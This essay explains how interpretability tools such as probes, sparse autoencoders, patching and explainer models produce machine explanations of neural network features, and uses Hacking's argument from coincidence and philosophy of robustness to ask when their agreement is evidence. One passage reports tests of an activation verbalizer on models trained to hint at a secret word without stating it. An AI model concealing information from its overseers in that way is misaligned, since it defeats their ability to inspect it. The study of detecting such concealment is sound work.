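# When agreement among interpretability methods is evidence that a machine explanation is true

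## Machine explanations of neural networks and why they are hard to check

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks, the trained systems behind chatbots, image recognisers and most other current AI. Mechanistic interpretability aims to understand how a network's components produce its behaviour, well enough to predict that behaviour on new inputs. Researchers once studied and labelled these components by hand, one at a time. That no longer works for large models, where an analysis routinely yields between a hundred thousand and ten million components, according to *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026). Software, usually another AI model, therefore does much of the labelling.

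A machine explanation is a statement, produced by a model or an automated tool, about what a part of a neural network represents or computes. A typical example is "this feature responds to legal text". Someone could use that explanation to build a monitor that detects when a chatbot is giving legal advice. But the explanation may be false, and there is normally no known right answer to check it against.

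### Activations, features and circuits

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. When a small model processes a lease, for example, one layer might produce 512 numbers for the word "herein" and another 512 for the next word. Each position in the list is called a neuron.

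The natural hope was that each neuron would stand for one thing. Mostly it doesn't. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, took apart a one-layer language model at the AI company Anthropic and found a neuron that responded to a mix of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their suspected cause is superposition: the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. A list of 512 numbers is also a point in a space with 512 dimensions, and a combination of neurons is a direction in that space. A feature, in this sense, is a direction. Bricken and colleagues write a token's activations **x** as

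**x** ≈ **b** + f₁(**x**)**d**₁ + f₂(**x**)**d**₂ + …

where **b** is a constant, each **d** is the direction of one feature, and each f(**x**) is the strength of that feature on this token. If legal text has a direction of its own, "herein" in a lease contains a lot of it and "butter" in a recipe contains none. The example is close to a real one: the list of features in Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* announcement includes legal language, next to DNA sequences and Hebrew.

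A circuit is a subgraph of a network said to carry out a given behaviour. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from several interpretability laboratories traced one in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, as it completed the sentence "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Features for Texas became active, followed by features that push the model towards saying Austin. The circuit also included a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

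### How each tool reaches a verdict

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. To build one for legal text, a researcher labels passages as legal text or not, runs the network over them, and trains the classifier to predict the labels from the activations alone. High accuracy on passages held back from training means that the information is present in that layer, and if the classifier is linear, its weights also give a direction in activation space. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two weaknesses. Probes can only find concepts that somebody has already thought of and defined well enough to label. They also detect correlations, so a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the network's output. Legal passages also tend to have long sentences, so a probe trained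 to detect legal text might detect sentence length instead.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set, without anyone supplying the concept. An encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the original activations from that list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises nonzero entries. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on 8 billion activation vectors and decomposed the activations of 512 neurons into 4,096 features.

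These features have no labels, so a researcher looks at the texts on which one is active, guesses what it represents and tests the guess. For a feature that seemed to respond to Arabic script, Bricken and colleagues found that such script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where it was strongly active. The feature did not fire on five instances of the Arabic prefix for "the", and a different Arabic feature fired on those five instead. A worse form of this problem is feature absorption, which anyone inspecting one feature at a time will miss. *DECODE* (2026) describes it as occurring when a feature appears to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions, where another feature takes over.

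A sparse autoencoder also loses some information when it rewrites a network's activations. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstruction from a 16-million-feature autoencoder. The resulting model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. The features also depend heavily on the autoencoder's training text. Autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked good features for the refusal of harmful requests, while ones trained on chat transcripts had them. Failing to find a legal feature is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks one.

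Circuit discovery relies on interventions, the most basic of which is patching. A researcher runs a model on "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is", copies one component's activations from the Italian run into the French one, and sees whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. If it does, that component matters for the difference between the two prompts. The experiment does not test what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Ablation is the special case in which the researcher sets a component to zero. A circuit discovery method repeats or approximates such interventions across the network, drops the parts that make little difference and keeps the remaining subgraph. Researchers then check whether the subgraph alone approximates the whole network's behaviour, whether it contains anything unnecessary and whether it leaves out anything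 that matters. Software now does the pruning, but Sharkey and colleagues note that it does not identify what each remaining part does.

An explainer model is a language model that explains another network's parts or activations in words. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to describe each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, based on texts and the neuron's activations on them. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open version of this method for sparse autoencoder features. It collects 40 snippets of 32 tokens on which a feature is active, marks the active tokens and prompts Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to write a short description. This costs about $200 per million features.

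The label depends on which snippets the explainer is given. Given only the snippets that activated one feature most strongly, it wrote that the feature stood for a buffer, something that separates or protects. Given snippets from the whole range of activation strengths, it wrote a clumsier label that covered buffer zones, "buffs" and the television character Buffy. Another model then used each label to pick out passages where the feature is active, and it was right 93% of the time with the broader label and 74% with the first.

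An activation verbalizer is an explainer model that takes in activations directly and describes them in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) start from a copy of the model they want to study. They give the copy a prompt containing a few placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. They then rescale the activations to a standard size and add them at the placeholders in the copy's early layers. They train the copy to answer on about a million examples, some of which ask about an assistant's hidden instructions, some of which are yes-or-no classifications, and some of which ask which words came just before or after the activations.

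The verbalizer was tested on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best rival method that looks inside the model. That is a real gain, but the verbalizer was still wrong about four times in five, and the fluency of an answer doesn't indicate whether it is right.

### Scoring a label

Nobody can read a million labels, so the usual check is automatic. A second model, the scorer, gets the label and some unseen text and predicts where the feature is active. In OpenAI's original version, called simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token, and the label's score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. The vast majority of the GPT-2 labels scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had a label that scored at least 0.8.

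Paulo and colleagues use tests that need less compute. In detection, the scorer is given whole passages and uses the label to predict which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given passages with certain tokens highlighted and judges whether the highlighting fits the label. The feature is active in half of the passages, so guessing scores about 50%. The median score for randomly assigned labels was 51% on both tests, and for real labels it was about 74% on detection and 76% on fuzzing.

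These numbers make the labels look more accurate than they are. Suppose a "legal text" label is right on 74% of active passages and 74% of inactive ones, and the feature is active in one passage per thousand, a high rate for such features. In ordinary text, the feature would then be active in only about one in 350 of the passages that match the label. The test is also too easy when researchers draw the inactive passages at random. A passage about football does not match "legal text", "formal prose" or "the word *shall*", so it cannot help show which of the three labels is right. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore adds harder passages, on which a similar feature is active but the feature under test is not. It also has two models from different companies, Qwen and Mistral, write labels and test each other's.

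The tests can conflict over one label. Paulo and colleagues had a feature whose label described verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 90% on fuzzing but 43% on detection, which is below chance. It names the right words, but such verbs appear in most English passages. Even consistently good scores show only that a label's words match the firing pattern. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* cites a finding that autoencoders trained on randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing, get scores similar to those trained on real ones. Bricken and colleagues ran a comparable control by shuffling their model's weights. When they inspected the features themselves, they could interpret only those that responded to a single token. Automatic scoring seems to be more lenient than human inspection.

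### One claim, five tools

Here is what each tool could contribute to the claim that a given feature responds to legal text.

| Tool | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A classifier trained on statutes and contracts finds a direction close to the feature's, and it still works on court rulings | The classifier works just as well with the feature's direction removed, or fails on rulings |
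| Sparse autoencoder | Nearly all tokens on which the feature is strongly active come from legal documents | It is also active on sermons and insurance brochures, or silent on many contracts |
| Patching | Setting the feature to zero makes the model worse at predicting contracts and leaves recipes alone | Nothing changes, or all formal writing suffers equally |
| Explainer model with a scorer | The label predicts activity on unseen passages, including near-misses such as company reports | "Formal prose" predicts it equally well |
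| Activation verbalizer | Fed the feature's direction, it describes law; fed a neighbouring direction, it does not | It describes law for many unrelated directions |

The methods in these rows test different claims. A probe tests what information a layer contains, while patching tests what the network uses. "Responds to" is strictly a claim about inputs, but some features are easier to explain by their effect on outputs. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that causes the model to produce words associated with reputation but has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it. A legal feature might be like this, active wherever a legal term could plausibly come next. Its label would then score badly while ablation gave a clean result, even though both methods were working correctly.

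### The missing answer key

In ordinary software, a programmer wrote each function and can explain what it is for, and the source code shows what it does. Developers of a neural network design the training process, which produces the network's mechanisms. Sharkey and colleagues write that developers almost never understand these mechanisms, and Lindsey and colleagues compare the resulting network to a living organism. Researchers can read every weight and activation exactly, but no document records what a feature is for, because nobody chose its purpose.

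Observing a network's behaviour is not enough to check an explanation of its internals, because many explanations fit the same behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person might do such sums by carrying, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Its correct answers would be the same either way. A model that drafts a decent contract may have one direction for legal text, separate directions for leases, statutes and citations, or only a general representation of formal prose and a large vocabulary. Even within a single network, several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour.

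Researchers usually fall back on human judgement. Bricken and colleagues looked for a metric that would show whether their autoencoder was working, found none satisfactory, and said they trusted no metric more than a person's opinion of the features. But people accept explanations easily. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study in which annotators gave very different meanings to the same directions in BERT, an earlier language model, depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. They also cite work in which arbitrarily chosen directions yielded plausible explanations. Researchers can build a network whose correct explanation is known by compiling a simple program into its weights, but that explanation doesn't apply to the network in the chatbot.

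The remaining check is to compare one tool with another. Sharkey and colleagues observe that much validation already consists of applying a second description method, and they take a conflicting description to invalidate the hypothesis. Suppose instead that the tools agree: the probe finds a legal direction, the autoencoder has a feature close to it, ablation hurts performance on contracts and nothing else, and the label "legal text" scores well. All four results come from the same activations, perhaps from the same collection of documents, and language models wrote and graded the label. How much more reason does this agreement give us to believe the explanation?

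## Hacking's argument from coincidence

Biologists had this problem with microscopes. Seeing the small parts of a cell requires lenses, stains and sliced specimens, and each of these can introduce artifacts, which are features that were never in the cell. In 1800, Xavier Bichat, whom many regard as the founder of the study of tissues, would not allow a microscope in his laboratory. Sixty years later, microscopists were still arguing over whether the globules they saw in living material were real, though the globules were in fact artifacts.

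Biologists now trust much of what they see through a microscope. In *Microscopes*, a chapter of *Representing and Intervening*, Ian Hacking (1983) tries to explain why this trust is justified. Part of his answer is that very different kinds of microscope show the same thing.

### Dots in square P

Hacking's example comes from his first experience in a laboratory. An electron microscope, which sends a beam of electrons through a specimen, shows small dots in blood platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot. Biologists call the dots dense bodies because they are dense to electrons and so show up without staining. The dots move and change as the cell develops or becomes diseased, so biologists guessed that they might do something important. But the dots might have been artifacts of the electron microscope, and Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that they were.

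Skaer tested this by looking for the same dots with a fluorescence microscope. A stained specimen absorbs light and re-emits it at another wavelength, and the microscope filters out the original light, so only the re-emitted light forms the picture. To make sure both pictures showed the same spot, he put platelet slices on a tiny metal grid with a capital letter in each square. He photographed the slices with the electron microscope, picked out those with a striking arrangement of dots and prepared them for fluorescence. If the arrangement was in square P of one picture, he could check square P of the other. The grid, the cell structure and the dots all matched, and five minutes after examining the finished pictures, Skaer knew he had been wrong.

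Hacking remarks that nobody in a laboratory spells out the reasoning, because people just look at the pictures. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. The two methods give the same detailed arrangement of dots in the same place.
2. The physical processes behind the methods, electron transmission and fluorescent re-emission, are unrelated.
3. If the dots were artifacts, such a match, found time and again, would be very improbable. Hacking calls it a "preposterous coincidence".
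4. So the dots are probably in the specimen.

The detail of the arrangement matters a lot. Two faulty microscopes could easily both show some dots somewhere in the platelet. But if we divide a slice into 100 spots and each microscope puts false dots on five of them at random, the chance that both mark the same five is about one in 75 million.

That figure only covers random errors, though. Two instruments could also put false dots in the same place because of a shared cause. The premise that the processes are unrelated excludes this for errors that arise inside the microscopes, but not for errors introduced into the slice beforehand. Such errors misled biologists about mesosomes, apparent structures in bacteria that came from preparing the specimen.

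Hacking thinks people need to know very little about an instrument to use this argument. His example is the field emission microscope, whose pictures of large molecules were first explained as a kind of shadow and later as diffraction effects. People went on trusting the pictures when the theory changed, and he thinks they were right to. Still, someone has to know enough physics to say that electron transmission and fluorescence have nothing in common. Hacking can take this for granted because, as he says, optics is so well understood that designers know in principle how an instrument will work before they build it.

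### What the match leaves open

Hacking deliberately limits his argument to whether the dots in some pictures are artifacts of the instruments or structures in the specimen. It requires no theory of the dots, because "dense body" just means something that shows up as dense under the electron microscope. Philosophers often make a broader argument in defense of science as a whole, that it would be a cosmic accident if a theory were false and still predicted so many different things correctly.

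Hacking also doesn't think the argument is conclusive. A driver on a hot day who sees dark patches in the same place on the road from several angles concludes that they are puddles, not a mirage. The driver may be wrong, and microscopists sometimes are too. Hacking also mentions that the dense bodies don't show up under every technique, but he doesn't count this against them.

The match also doesn't show what the dots are. Hacking says biologists have to turn to biochemistry for that. He recalls a 1947 cover of *Life* magazine with an electron micrograph that the editors labelled the first photograph of the gene. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent later said that the title had made no sense, given how little anyone then understood about genes. There may well have been nothing wrong with the picture, but the editors' label claimed something that no picture could have shown.

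Biologists gain confidence from interfering with a cell as well as from agreement between microscopes. A biologist who pushes a fine glass needle through a cell wall, injects fluid into one part and watches the result through the microscope has good reason to think that the part is there. Hacking also has a separate, better-known argument from interference, which is easy to confuse with the argument from coincidence. Miller's *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?* presents it as the claim that things such as electrons are real because physicists manipulate them to study something else. Reiner and Pierson (1995) object that this argument relies on inference to the best explanation, which Hacking hoped to do without. The two arguments need different evidence, since a biologist can match dots without touching them and can inject a cell while using only one microscope.

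### The argument of the grid

Hacking makes a companion argument about lettered grids. Manufacturers draw a large grid in pen and ink with a letter in each square, shrink the drawing photographically, and deposit metal on the result. The finished disc is barely visible to the naked eye, but a dozen kinds of microscope that work on unrelated principles all show the original letters. Hacking says that to deny the disc is really a tiny lettered grid, you would need to believe in an evil demon that rigs microscopes.

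Unlike the platelet, the grid has a structure people know because they made it. They can therefore use it to check whether a microscope shows the right letters, much as researchers can test an interpretability method on a neural network in which they have deliberately planted a mechanism. Agreement between two microscopes about platelets doesn't provide this check. A microscope that passes on grids may still fail on platelets, because a grid is metal, with sharp edges and high contrast, and living tissue is mostly transparent.

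### Van Fraassen's reply

Hacking was arguing against Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, this view holds that science aims only at theories that are right about what people can observe, where observing means perceiving without instruments. On this view, people looking through a microscope see an image rather than a cell, and they may remain agnostic about what produces it.

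Van Fraassen replied in the 1985 volume *Images of Science*. *Microscopes and the Theory-Ladenness of Experience in Bas van Fraassen's Recent Work* (Kusch 2015) summarises the reply. One objection is that we may have produced the agreement ourselves. If engineers adjusted one microscope until its output looked right by the standard of another, the two do not provide independent evidence.

This is a good objection to many cases of agreement, but I doubt it applies to Skaer's. Adjusting a fluorescence microscope on old specimens doesn't determine where the dots will appear in square P of a new one, and Skaer expected a mismatch. The objection is much stronger when someone tunes a method on the result it is later supposed to confirm. If a researcher adjusts a sparse autoencoder until it recovers the directions probes have already found, its agreement with those probes adds no evidence.

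Van Fraassen also argues that the match can be explained without claiming that the images are faithful pictures of a tiny structure, because similar mechanisms produce similar images from the same input. If the mechanisms are similar, van Fraassen is rejecting the premise that the processes are unrelated, and Hacking's argument fails for that reason. If they are not, the common arrangement has to come from the input, which is more or less what Hacking wanted to show. The input could still have some feature that makes both microscopes produce dots without itself being laid out as dots.

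Van Fraassen objects that the argument of the grid is circular. We know that the microscope's picture is accurate because the shrinking process preserved the drawing, but part of our evidence that it did is that the microscope shows the letters. Hacking practically invites this objection by saying that we can check the manufacturing process with the microscope. The argument is less circular than it looks, because photographers can check the first stages of shrinking by eye, and it would be odd if the process began to scramble letters just as they became too small to read. But a constructive empiricist would not accept this inference from the visible stages to the invisible ones.

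Van Fraassen's later paper *Constructive Empiricism Now* (2001) compares microscope images to rainbows. People agree about a rainbow, cameras record it, and its angle is always 42 degrees, yet there is no coloured arch in the sky. He calls it a public hallucination. We can tell the arch isn't there because observers in different places put it in different locations. Hacking's driver relied on the same test when the patches on the road stayed put. Van Fraassen grants that microscope images pass this test, in the sense that we can consistently treat them as images of real things. But he argues that we can check a tree's reflection in water by looking at the tree, whereas with a cell we have to assume that the image and the object correspond.

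Kusch thinks the 1985 reply is right, but says it did not persuade most readers or Hacking himself. Seager calls it "formally correct yet fundamentally unsatisfying". Much of the dispute is about whether to believe in things too small to see, which matters less for neural networks because researchers can read every activation exactly. The worries about tuning and about similar mechanisms apply fully to neural networks.

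### Perrin's measurements and Mayo's objection

The physicist Jean Perrin supplied the other standard example of agreement. Early in the twentieth century he gathered estimates of Avogadro's number, which is the number of molecules in a gram mole, a standard quantity of a substance. They came from thirteen phenomena, among them the viscosity of gases, the blue of the sky, radioactivity and Brownian motion, the jitter of small particles suspended in a fluid. The estimates all came out at around 70 × 10²². (The modern value is about 60 × 10²².)

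Unlike Skaer's microscopes, which all showed the same arrangement in one specimen, Perrin's experiments examined quite different things. Their results still agreed on a single number, which could have had almost any value. The philosopher Wesley Salmon used Perrin's case in 1984 to argue that atoms and molecules are real. He took the agreement as strong evidence that the experiments were "not fully independent" and that the existence of molecules connected their results.

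Mayo (1986), in *Cartwright, Causality, and Coincidence*, argues that this inference is premature. She is mainly responding to the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who had said that it would be a coincidence if Perrin's results were all artifacts and still agreed so closely. Mayo accepts that the agreement is no accident, but she argues that evidence that the experiments are connected is not yet evidence that molecules connect them. Her example is a photograph with a halo of light around someone's head. The halo keeps appearing with different cameras and in different laboratories, so it doesn't come from a pinhole in the film box. It could still come from a mirror, a stained-glass window or, some might say, the sitter's psychic powers.

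The history supports her. Similar estimates of molecular size existed long before Perrin's work, and some physicists took Brownian motion to show that molecules move in a coordinated way, the opposite of what Perrin concluded. Perrin also pointed out that eliminating Avogadro's number from his thirteen equations would leave twelve that connected only visible quantities.

According to Mayo, evidence must meet two conditions to justify naming a cause. It must be probable if the hypothesis is true, and very improbable under every available alternative. Agreement alone often meets only the first condition.

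Mayo finds the missing part in a less famous piece of Perrin's work. He recorded the positions of grains of gamboge, a plant resin, every 30 seconds and collected 500 displacements. If random collisions with molecules push the grains around, the displacements should scatter around their starting point in proportions that probability theory predicts. If currents or coordinated motion in the liquid push them, neighbouring grains should drift together and the proportions should differ from the prediction. The proportions Perrin found matched the prediction. His experiments also differed enough that a bias undetected in one was likely to show up in another. Mayo adds that several experiments gave close to the expected value of Avogadro's number even though Perrin and others showed that the experiments' assumptions did not hold, so the agreement alone would not have revealed those errors.

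This objection mostly doesn't affect Hacking's claim, because he wanted only to rule out artifacts, and Mayo agrees that a match can do that. The objection applies to any further claim about what the dots are.

### The same argument for a probe and a sparse autoencoder

Now go back to the feature that supposedly responds to legal text. Suppose that a researcher has trained a probe for legal text on a layer of 512 neurons, and has separately trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features, one of which somebody has labelled "legal text". The argument becomes:

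1. The probe's direction and the feature's direction nearly coincide, and both are strong on the same tokens of the same documents.
2. The processes that produced the two directions are unrelated.
3. If the direction were an artifact of the tools, such a match would be very improbable.
4. So the direction is probably in the network's activations.

Matching is easier to do well here than it was for Skaer. Every token in every document has an exact address, so the researcher can confirm without a lettered grid that both tools are being applied to the same place. Cosine similarity measures how close two directions are, and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero. The researcher will have searched all 4,096 features for the one closest to the probe, but even the best match among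 4,096 random directions would reach only about 0.16, so a similarity of 0.8 is clearly not luck.

However, 0.16 is too low a baseline. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, and training can pull both tools towards those directions. A fairer baseline would be how close the nearest feature comes to a second probe trained on the same passages with the labels shuffled.

The premise that the processes are unrelated is harder to defend. The tools do differ in that only the probe depends on human labels, so an annotator who carelessly marked sermons as legal would mislead the probe but not affect the autoencoder. Both tools use the same activations, which is no more a fault than both microscopes being used on the same platelet. But both also rely on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction, and if the network stored legal text in some other form, both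 would still return a direction. Hacking knew from optics that his two processes had nothing in common, and there is no comparable theory for these tools. People know exactly how the tools are built, but much less about how each one goes wrong.

That weakens the third premise as well. The match is very improbable if the artifacts would have been random, but quite probable if both tools share a bias. So the argument gives some support to the claim that the direction exists, but less than it gave in the platelet case. How much less depends on how the tools' errors are related.

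"There" here means only that the network's activations vary along this direction in step with something in the text. Finding out whether the network uses the direction calls for ablation, the counterpart of the biologists' glass needle.

### "It is there" and "it means this"

A direction can represent legal text only if it exists, so the claim that it represents legal text can't be more probable than the claim that it exists. The evidence from matching also supports the claim about legal text much less.

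Some invented numbers show how much less. A researcher initially gives a 50% chance that the direction is an artifact, 20% that it represents "legal text", 20% "formal prose" and 10% "long sentences". She expects the probe and the feature to match with 90% probability if the direction is real, whatever it represents, and 1% if it is an artifact. They match, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the direction is real rises from 50% to about 99%. The probabilities of "legal text" and "formal prose" each rise from 20% to about 40%. More matches of the same kind will never push "legal text" above 40%, because each match supports all three interpretations equally.

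This slightly understates the probe's value as evidence, since it learned from legal labels. A match with the probe is strong evidence against meanings such as "recipes". But it does little to distinguish legal text from features that tend to accompany it in the training passages, and these are the serious alternatives. Mayo's second condition fails for the same reason, since the match would be just as likely if the direction tracked formal prose.

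A name like "dense body" avoids the problem because it implies almost nothing about the object. The equivalent for a network would be "feature 2,317". The label "legal text" is more like the caption on the cover of *Life*, and using it requires a different kind of evidence.

Perrin's grains suggest a way to get agreement about a feature's meaning, which is to test cases where the rival meanings predict different results. For example, a tenancy dispute in slangy text messages is about law but isn't formal, while a sermon is formal and has long sentences but isn't about law. If the feature is strongly active on the text messages and inactive on the sermon, that is evidence against "formal prose" and "long sentences." If a probe trained on different documents shows the same pattern, and zeroing the feature makes predictions worse on the text messages but not on the sermon, the methods agree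 about the meaning as well.

Even then, the tests only exclude meanings that somebody thought of. Mayo accepts this limit for physics, where she asks scientists to exclude the alternatives that are practically available. The limit is more worrying for neural networks, which may not divide up text the way people do. The direction might track something that no one has a word for, perhaps text in which one party imposes a duty on another. That would cover contracts and the text messages, but also school rules and some recipes for homemade explosives. A researcher who compared only "legal text" with "formal prose" would choose the better of two wrong labels, and every method would agree on it.

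## Kinds of agreement: robustness, stability, replication and universality

A researcher defending the label "legal text" for a feature could point to several kinds of agreement. Her probe and sparse autoencoder may find the same direction, and the autoencoder may find that direction again after retraining. Another laboratory may repeat her analysis and reach the same label, or she may find a similar feature in a different model. People tend to call a feature "robust" in any of these cases, but each kind of agreement rules out different mistakes.

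### Levins and Wimsatt

The idea of robustness as agreement comes partly from population biology. The ecologist Richard Levins pointed out in 1966 that every mathematical model of a population simplifies nature, so a prediction may come from the biology or from the simplifications. Maps simplify too, but map readers know that distances on a map correspond to real distances and that the colours are arbitrary. It is often unclear which parts of a population model correspond to nature.

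Levins treated one problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models all gave a similar result, he called it a robust theorem. He summed up the method as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". One such theorem was about niche breadth, roughly the range of conditions in which a species can live. Changes over time, patchy habitat and low productivity all affect it in similar ways, because each makes the environment more uncertain.

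The philosopher William Wimsatt took the term from Levins and applied it far beyond ecology in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), which Soler, Trizio and colleagues (2012) reprint in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science*. The edge of a table is robust in Wimsatt's sense because people can both see it and feel it. He describes robustness analysis as a procedure:

1. Examine several independent ways of deriving, identifying or measuring something.
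2. Find what stays the same across them.
3. Work out how far the sameness extends and what it depends on.
4. Explain the cases where it breaks down.

Two tools are worth testing on more cases even after they match. If a probe and a feature agree on contracts but disagree on wills, finding out why could reveal what the direction tracks.

Wimsatt also explains why several short arguments are better than one long one. Suppose each step of an argument has a 10% chance of being wrong, and errors in different steps are independent. A five-step argument is then error-free only 59% of the time, while five separate one-step arguments for the same conclusion would all be wrong only one time in 100,000. Many machine explanations are long arguments. A researcher trains an autoencoder, picks a feature, collects passages, gets a label from a language model and uses the label to describe a circuit. A mistake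 at any of these stages can make the description wrong.

The figure of 100,000 depends on the errors being unrelated. Wimsatt's example of related errors comes from a dispute about group selection, the idea that natural selection acts on groups as well as individuals. The biologist Michael Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models, almost all of which predicted that group selection would rarely matter. Yet in Wade's experiments with flour beetles, group selection could overwhelm individual selection acting in the opposite direction.

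The models differed in many respects, but each made at least three of the same five unrealistic assumptions, all of which counted against group selection. One was that a single gene controls the trait in question, whereas several genes controlled it in Wade's beetles. Wimsatt blames a shared habit of thinking of a group as a mere collection of individuals, rather than prejudice, because some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection. He calls agreement of this kind pseudo-robustness.

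### Which kind applies to interpretability

Woodward (2006), in *Some varieties of robustness*, warns that people use "robustness" for several notions, and that what justifies one may not justify another. Derivational robustness, as *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation* describes it, means that one result follows from several partly overlapping sets of modelling assumptions, as Levins's theorems do. Inferential robustness means that a set of data supports the same conclusion when researchers analyse it under different assumptions. Measurement robustness means that different measuring procedures give the same result, as Perrin's experiments did for Avogadro's number. Causal robustness means that a relationship still holds when conditions change, as when a drug works in both young and old patients.

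Each of these has a counterpart in interpretability. If several simplified mathematical models of a network all predicted superposition, that would be derivational robustness. A feature has inferential robustness if an autoencoder extracts it from the same activations under two settings. Its effect has causal robustness if zeroing it harms predictions on contracts, wills and court rulings. The match between a probe and an autoencoder is measurement robustness, which is the kind Hacking's argument from coincidence depends on.

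Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016), in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, call a slightly broader version triangulation. They mean using several independent methods to detect the same property or phenomenon, whether or not the methods produce a number. They think it works because each method has its own typical errors and biases.

Whether two methods count as independent depends on the claim. Kuorikoski and Marchionni give the example of two brain-imaging techniques: fMRI, which tracks oxygen in the blood, and MEG, which tracks the tiny currents that neurons produce. The two are fairly independent as evidence that a brain area is active, but not as evidence of what the area does, because using either one for that purpose relies on the same hypotheses about which mental functions happen where.

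A probe and an autoencoder may provide fairly independent evidence that a direction exists, but not that it means "legal text", because researchers using either method usually assume that the passages where a direction is active show what it means. A third method that relies on this assumption would add little evidence about the meaning. *Evidential Variety and Mixed-Methods Research in Social Science* (Kuorikoski and Marchionni, 2023) makes the general point that variety of evidence matters and that variety of methods is no substitute for it.

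Robert Hudson claims that triangulation has no value as evidence and that scientists don't use it. Kuorikoski and Marchionni reply that critics often show only that triangulation can fail. Its defenders should accept this, since triangulation, like most scientific tools, can make a conclusion more reliable without guaranteeing it.

### A different use of "triangulation"

Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, uses the same word for a test of circuits in models that handle many languages. The main example is a circuit that makes a model choose gender-inclusive wording when it translates into French. To accept the circuit, a researcher needs three results:

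- **Necessity:** ablating the circuit damages the behaviour.
- **Sufficiency:** copying in the circuit's activations from a sentence with a different gender requirement changes the behaviour in the predicted direction.
- **Invariance:** both effects persist when the source sentence changes from English to German or Spanish and its meaning stays the same.

Patching between sentences with the same meaning should also change very little, as should patching parts of the network that only track which language the text is in. The circuit's score is the proportion of these interventions that have the predicted outcome. The score has to reach a threshold in every language, so a circuit that fails in Spanish does not pass even if its average is high. Long proposes running the same tests on placebo circuits, such as random ones, and setting the threshold so that few of them pass.

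The rule is a good check for causal robustness. It would reject a supposed "legal text" circuit that works only on English jargon such as "hereinafter", but it would not reveal an error that patching makes in every language. Every test is a form of patching or ablation, so this isn't triangulation in Kuorikoski and Marchionni's terms.

The rule could also exclude a true explanation, because a network may have a circuit that handles only English legal jargon. Long allows a mechanism to use somewhat different circuits in different languages, with a learned map that translates activations between them. That helps when the network does the same job differently in each language, but not when it does the job in only one language.

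### Stability, replication and universality

Here is how the other kinds of agreement compare with robustness on the legal-text feature.

| Kind | What the researcher finds | What it makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | She retrains the autoencoder from a new random start and gets nearly the same feature | The feature is an accident of one training run | Autoencoders of this type divide up text in a misleading way every time |
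| Replication | Another team repeats the analysis with its own code and gets the same label | A bug, a lucky choice of examples or selective reporting | The procedure itself is faulty |
| Universality | A similar feature appears in a different model | The feature is a peculiarity of one network | The tool makes the same mistake on both networks |
| Robustness | A probe and an ablation experiment point to the same direction | An error that only one of the tools makes | An assumption that all the tools share |

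Stability is the easiest kind of agreement to get and to overrate, because a method can be consistently wrong. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is stable. Buzzoni (2017), in *Robustness, intersubjective reproducibility, and scientific realism*, accordingly distinguishes robustness as insensitivity to changed settings from robustness as agreement among independent sources. Instability is more informative than stability. If a feature disappears whenever the researcher changes the random start, she has reason to doubt that the network contains it in that form.

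Rerunning an analysis on the same data also cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together in those data. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model and a collection of texts in which all the men are doctors and all the doctors are men. A neuron that is active for "doctor" may represent the profession or the gender, and rerunning the analysis on these texts a thousand times would not show which. Testing the neuron on one text about a woman doctor would be more useful. Lee and colleagues therefore call an interpretation reproducible only if it holds on new kinds of input, which is a stronger requirement than stability.

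Replication matters even when different methods agree. Wimsatt cites a 1971 study of 135 women in college dormitories, whose menstrual cycles appeared to synchronise within 17 groups, as an example of something that more than one method can detect, because a separate study of friendships would have picked out the same groups. Several later studies failed to find synchrony. The match between cycles and friendships could not rule out a problem in how one team had collected or analysed the data.

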